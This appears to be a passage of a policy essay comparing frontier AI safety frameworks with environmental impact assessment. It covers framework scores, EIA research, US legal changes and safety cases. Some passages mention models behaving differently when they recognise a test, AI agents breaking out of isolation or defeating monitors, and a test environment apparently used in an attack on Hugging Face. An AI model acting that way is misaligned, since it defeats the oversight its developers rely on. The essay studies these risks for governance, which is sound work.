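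The gap between the median and best practice is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, but only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, described a formal risk committee of managers. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for frontier AI. The gaps revealed by the comparison with EIA also differ in whether methods for closing them exist. Governments already know how to run a comment period or publish reasons for a decision, but estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack needs new research.

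Some of the lowest scores were for processes to discover unknown risks, on which nine companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that both had become vaguer. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave "2x" the historical rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 dropped that example and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed many uses of "would" to "may" in its framework between February and August 2025. Neither company explained these changes, whereas Anthropic gave its reasons at length when it ended its unconditional promise to pause.

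The scores cover what companies promise in their frameworks, not how well the promised processes work or whether the companies follow them. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. The scores could also be biased, because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but readers can check for this in the published reasons for each score.

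The scores also exclude system cards, and for Anthropic they cover version 2.2 of its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later assessed nine companies. On safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers in the institute's longer edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), acknowledged that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

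### Gaps that both tests find

The table compares the main EIA gaps with the results of the twelve-framework study.

| EIA item | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Ten of twelve companies score 10 per cent or less on tracking risks outside their own models |
| Significance | No company defines acceptable risk by combining probability with severity |
| Effect of mitigation | No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks |
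| Independent review | No company promises to leave outside evaluators' findings alone |
| Consultation | Almost every company scores zero on seeking outside advice about how much risk to accept |
| Alternatives | The results cover promises to pause, but not comparisons with a smaller or different model |
| Notice to other states | The results cover information for governments in general, with no separate score for affected states |
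| Challenge in court | No score |

The two tests have different origins but lead to much the same finding on the first five items. (On independent review, Anthropic has since agreed not to veto METR's reports, though it can still redact them.) Only EIA reveals the last three gaps, because risk management in a bank or an airline concerns how a company controls its own activities, on the assumption that it will carry them out.

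For example, Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent for sharing information. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard, and G42 had promised to give more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. An assessment under Espoo would focus on whether they had notified other countries' governments.

The study also gives credit for two things that an EIA leaves out. One is a senior risk officer, which GovAI traces back to the first version of Anthropic's policy. The other is protection for employees who report breaches, on which Anthropic scored 90 per cent because staff could report anonymously and the policy protected them from retaliation. An EIA authority seldom asks whether a dam builder's engineers feel free to speak up, but the question matters more for AI because employees may be the only people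 who see a dangerous model before its release.

### The objection that the frameworks are too confident

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than humans, made a more basic criticism in 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that none estimated the total risk a company was creating or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

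They wanted companies to estimate the chance of failure at several points. A company might not think of a dangerous ability, its tests might miss the ability, or its safeguards might not work. Suppose a model has such an ability and the chances of these three failures are 10, 20 and 30 per cent respectively (the figures are invented). The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is also about 50 per cent. A company that considered only its safeguards would estimate the chance of failure at 30 per cent.

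Collman and colleagues objected most to how companies treated poorly understood risks. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 promised to make a compelling case that no untested threat posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argued that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to look for unknown categories of risk "as they emerge", which they considered too late. OpenAI had dropped that promise by the time of the twelve-framework study.

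Companies' later documents answer part of the criticism. Anthropic now has to analyse the remaining risk from each threat in absolute terms, though it still expresses the result in words. Collman and colleagues anticipated the objection that a made-up probability is worse than none, and argued that a published guess at least gives critics something specific to dispute. Their points about missing estimates do not depend on their far more contested belief that frontier research is very likely to end in a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

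An ordinary EIA would not satisfy them either. Its report must describe the main uncertainties, but it need not add up the total risk or estimate the chance that the assessors missed something. For a bridge this is usually tolerable because, as Collman and colleagues put it, even a catastrophic failure will not kill a billion people.

### How accurate EIA predictions have been

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) compared 865 predictions about 28 British projects with what happened. They visited sites, interviewed people and searched records.

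They could check only 488 of the predictions, of which 383 (79 per cent) were accurate or nearly so. The other 377 were impossible to check, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. Confirmed successes therefore made up 44 per cent of all the predictions, though the true success rate could be much higher. A prediction that traffic noise "may increase slightly" is hard to prove wrong, so vague wording can make an assessment look better than it is.

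Only six effects occurred that no one had predicted. This is reassuring about relying on lists of known effects, at least for British planning projects, where assessors had seen many similar schemes. AI developers have less experience to draw on, as the unforeseen failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks showed.

### Whether EIA changes what gets built

An accurate report achieves little if the project goes ahead unchanged. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 assessment reports from seven countries. Authorities had approved 78 per cent of the projects and rejected 4 per cent. The rest were still awaiting a decision, so the approval rate among decided projects was about 95 per cent.

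The assessments may still have had an effect, since the worst proposals may never reach the report stage and a developer may move a road away from a marsh before submitting anything. But Singh and colleagues found reasons to doubt the reports. In those that listed significant effects both before and after mitigation, the assessors judged that 425 of the 447 significant effects with a planned remedy would no longer be significant once the remedy was in place. No report in the sample documented both how well its remedies would work and how uncertain that was.

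The mining reports show how this can mislead an authority. Acid water can drain from a mine for decades or centuries after it closes. Most of the nine reports on mines with this risk covered no more than four years after closure, and only one covered a period in line with the scientific evidence.

Several of the reports' weaknesses also appear in the AI documents. Every report relied on professional judgement for most or all of its findings on significance, and 69 per cent did not clearly explain their criteria. Only 4 per cent considered whether cumulative effects might strengthen or weaken one another. Many of the reports would probably have earned no more than "partly supplied" for significance, mitigation and cumulative effects under the ratings used for the system cards.

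On content, AI developers fall further short of EIA law than of common EIA practice. The gaps in timing and authority remain even when the comparison is with practice, because even a poor EIA normally has to be written before construction, and a public body has to read it and decide.

### Delay and the retreat in American law

Critics of EIA complain more often about delay than about inaccuracy. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, once reported that the average full impact statement ran to over 600 pages and took about four and a half years. In 2023, Congress set limits of two years and, in most cases, 150 pages. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024. Full statements account for only about 1 per cent of reviews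 under NEPA.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The group favours regulation, and the White House figures came from an administration defending its own record, but according to both sources, most projects avoid the long procedure.

Two years would still be far too long for a frontier model. Anthropic launched three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A 2.2-year assessment that began on the day of the first launch would end in August 2028. Much of the work in an EIA, such as counting birds through the seasons, has no equivalent for AI, so an AI assessment could be much quicker. But it would have to be a different procedure, with fixed deadlines and a narrow scope.

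American law has also become less demanding about reviews. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A federal board had approved the line after an assessment of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the assessment inadequate because the board had not properly studied the extra drilling at one end of the route and the refining at the other.

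The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though three justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study, and that the board did not have to examine separate projects that the railway might encourage. Even if an assessment is flawed, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think a better assessment might have changed the agency's decision.

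If a federal agency ever licensed AI training runs, it could use that reasoning to argue that an attack by a customer was a separate act, much as an oil well is separate from a railway. Two months after that decision, the International Court of Justice took a broader view of downstream effects in its opinion on climate change. The broader view fits AI better, since most of the harm that safety frameworks describe would come from what people do with a finished model.

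CEQ had already withdrawn its NEPA regulations in April 2025, after they had guided federal agencies for more than 40 years. The Act still requires an environmental impact statement and a study of alternatives, but each agency now follows its own procedures. Several agencies no longer have to publish a draft for comment. An AI developer that consults nobody would therefore compare better with American practice now than in 2024, even if its own practices had not improved.

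The European Union's directive and Espoo, which supply the list of contents used here, are less affected. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, which would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. These reforms are evidence that long assessments provoke political opposition, which anyone designing an assessment for AI should take seriously.

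### Who decides what counts as an impact

Legal and social researchers considered EIA as a model for regulating algorithms before the first safety frameworks appeared. They were mostly concerned with systems that score job applicants or decide who gets a benefit.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that such assessments have two purposes. They should make a company consider harm early, while it can still change the design, and leave a record from which policymakers can learn. Regulators depend on the company's knowledge for both. Selbst expected commercial pressure and fear of lawsuits to weaken the first purpose, as staff turned the assessment into a form that protected the company, though the second purpose might survive.

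Events in 2026 offer some support for this. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not change the company's decision to release a model, but METR could read the report and publish the faults in the staff survey, so the next assessor of automated research can avoid them.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues raised a different problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argued that assessors construct impacts in order to measure harms, and that these impacts can differ from the harms people experience. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has a good deal of power over the result. A company might measure the gap between men's and women's pass rates in a recruitment test, while the harm to a rejected applicant could be six months without work and no explanation.

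Safety frameworks give companies the same power. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its framework no longer had a threshold for the possible harm to voters, though that harm had not changed. Experts likewise chose the number of critical failures in a virus protocol as a measure, and it may or may not match the real danger closely.

Metcalf and colleagues proposed letting affected people help to define the impacts. In five of the seven New Zealand environmental assessment reports that Singh and colleagues reviewed, teams of Māori stakeholders did this by identifying the cultural values at risk and assessing the effects on those values. Only the New Zealand reports stated that consultation had directly shaped the findings on significance. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly proposed that companies seeking access to a national collection of medical images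 discuss their assessments with patients before a committee decided on access.

This is easier with a hospital's images than with a general-purpose model, which has no obvious group of patients to invite. It would also be unwise to ask a public meeting to set the threshold for help with pathogens. But hospitals, banks and election officials could help a company decide which harms to measure, without seeing any dangerous details.

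*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) takes the criticism further and argues for assessing impacts instead of models. Laboratory tests are far removed from the people whom a system scores or advises. If official records leave out migrant children, for example, a model that relies on those records may miss them too, and a test based on the same records will not reveal the mistake. The argument is persuasive for systems already in use, especially where public bodies have little money for technical tests. For a rare catastrophe, though, an assessor cannot wait for data on the impact, so tests of the model remain necessary.

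### Where the analogy is weakest

Unlike a dam, which stays in one place and changes little in ten years, a model has no site, and its developer or users can change what it does within days by adding a tool or new instructions. EIA can handle changes to a project, but it is designed for occasional ones, so an authority that reopened its assessment whenever a company updated a model would never finish.

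AI assessment also differs from environmental assessment because people who want to misuse a model search for gaps in its safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Environmental assessors have little experience of subjects that react to the assessment. Computer security is a better guide here because its specialists assume from the start that someone will attack.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety by learning from accidents. EIA depends on similar learning, since monitoring one dam improves the forecast for the next. If a single AI failure could cause permanent damage around the world, there might be no later project in which to apply what was learned.

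EIA also rarely forbids anything. This can be reasonable for a motorway, because voters may accept losing a wood in exchange for shorter journeys. It is much harder to defend for an activity that could kill thousands of people in other countries. Someone who finds the worst predictions about AI plausible could fairly say that a well-documented approval would offer no protection.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on EIA alone, but much weaker reasons for safety frameworks to leave out parts of it. A model has no site, which makes it harder to identify who should receive notice, but a company can still compare a large training run with a smaller one. Irreversibility even strengthens the case for assessing before training, because a mistake may be impossible to correct afterwards.

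### Safety cases as a rival or a complement

Safety cases address some of these weaknesses. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides that main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one, so a reviewer can look for the weakest part of the argument.

For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three usual kinds of argument. Suppose a company wants to run AI agents on its own network and has to show that they will not damage anyone else's systems:

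- **Inability:** the agents lack the skill to break out. The evidence would be failed attempts in difficult tests.
- **Control:** the agents could not cause the damage even if they tried. The evidence would be attacks on the isolation and the monitors.
- **Alignment:** the agents are unlikely to try. The evidence would come from their behaviour and from studies of their internal workings.

An argument that the model was unable to cause harm would have been weak for the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the safety case would have depended largely on the isolation of the test environment. A reviewer who read that case would have known to test the isolation first.

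The two procedures differ in purpose.

| | EIA | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What would this project do, compared with the alternatives? | Is this system safe enough for this use? |
| Public | Must have a chance to comment | Usually has no part |
| If the result is bad | The authority may still approve the project | The system should not operate |
| After approval | Monitoring, with a new assessment for major changes | Revision when the system or the evidence changes |

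Safety cases are stricter about the result than environmental impact assessments, and they suit a system that keeps changing. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and a regulator must accept the case before a platform can operate. Under most AI frameworks, the company both writes the case and accepts it.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. The format encourages people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, so independent critics are as important for a safety case as for an EIA.

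A company could use a safety case as the part of a wider assessment that covers severe accidents and misuse. The rest would cover alternatives, less extreme effects and the views of people outside the company. Nuclear power stations already need both a safety case and an EIA. Britain's Hinkley Point C had an EIA, and the nuclear regulator separately examined its safety case. Yet in 2016 the committee that reviews compliance with the Espoo Convention found that Britain had breached it by not contacting other countries that a severe accident might affect. British officials considered such an accident very unlikely, but the committee held that those countries should still have had the chance to ask about it.
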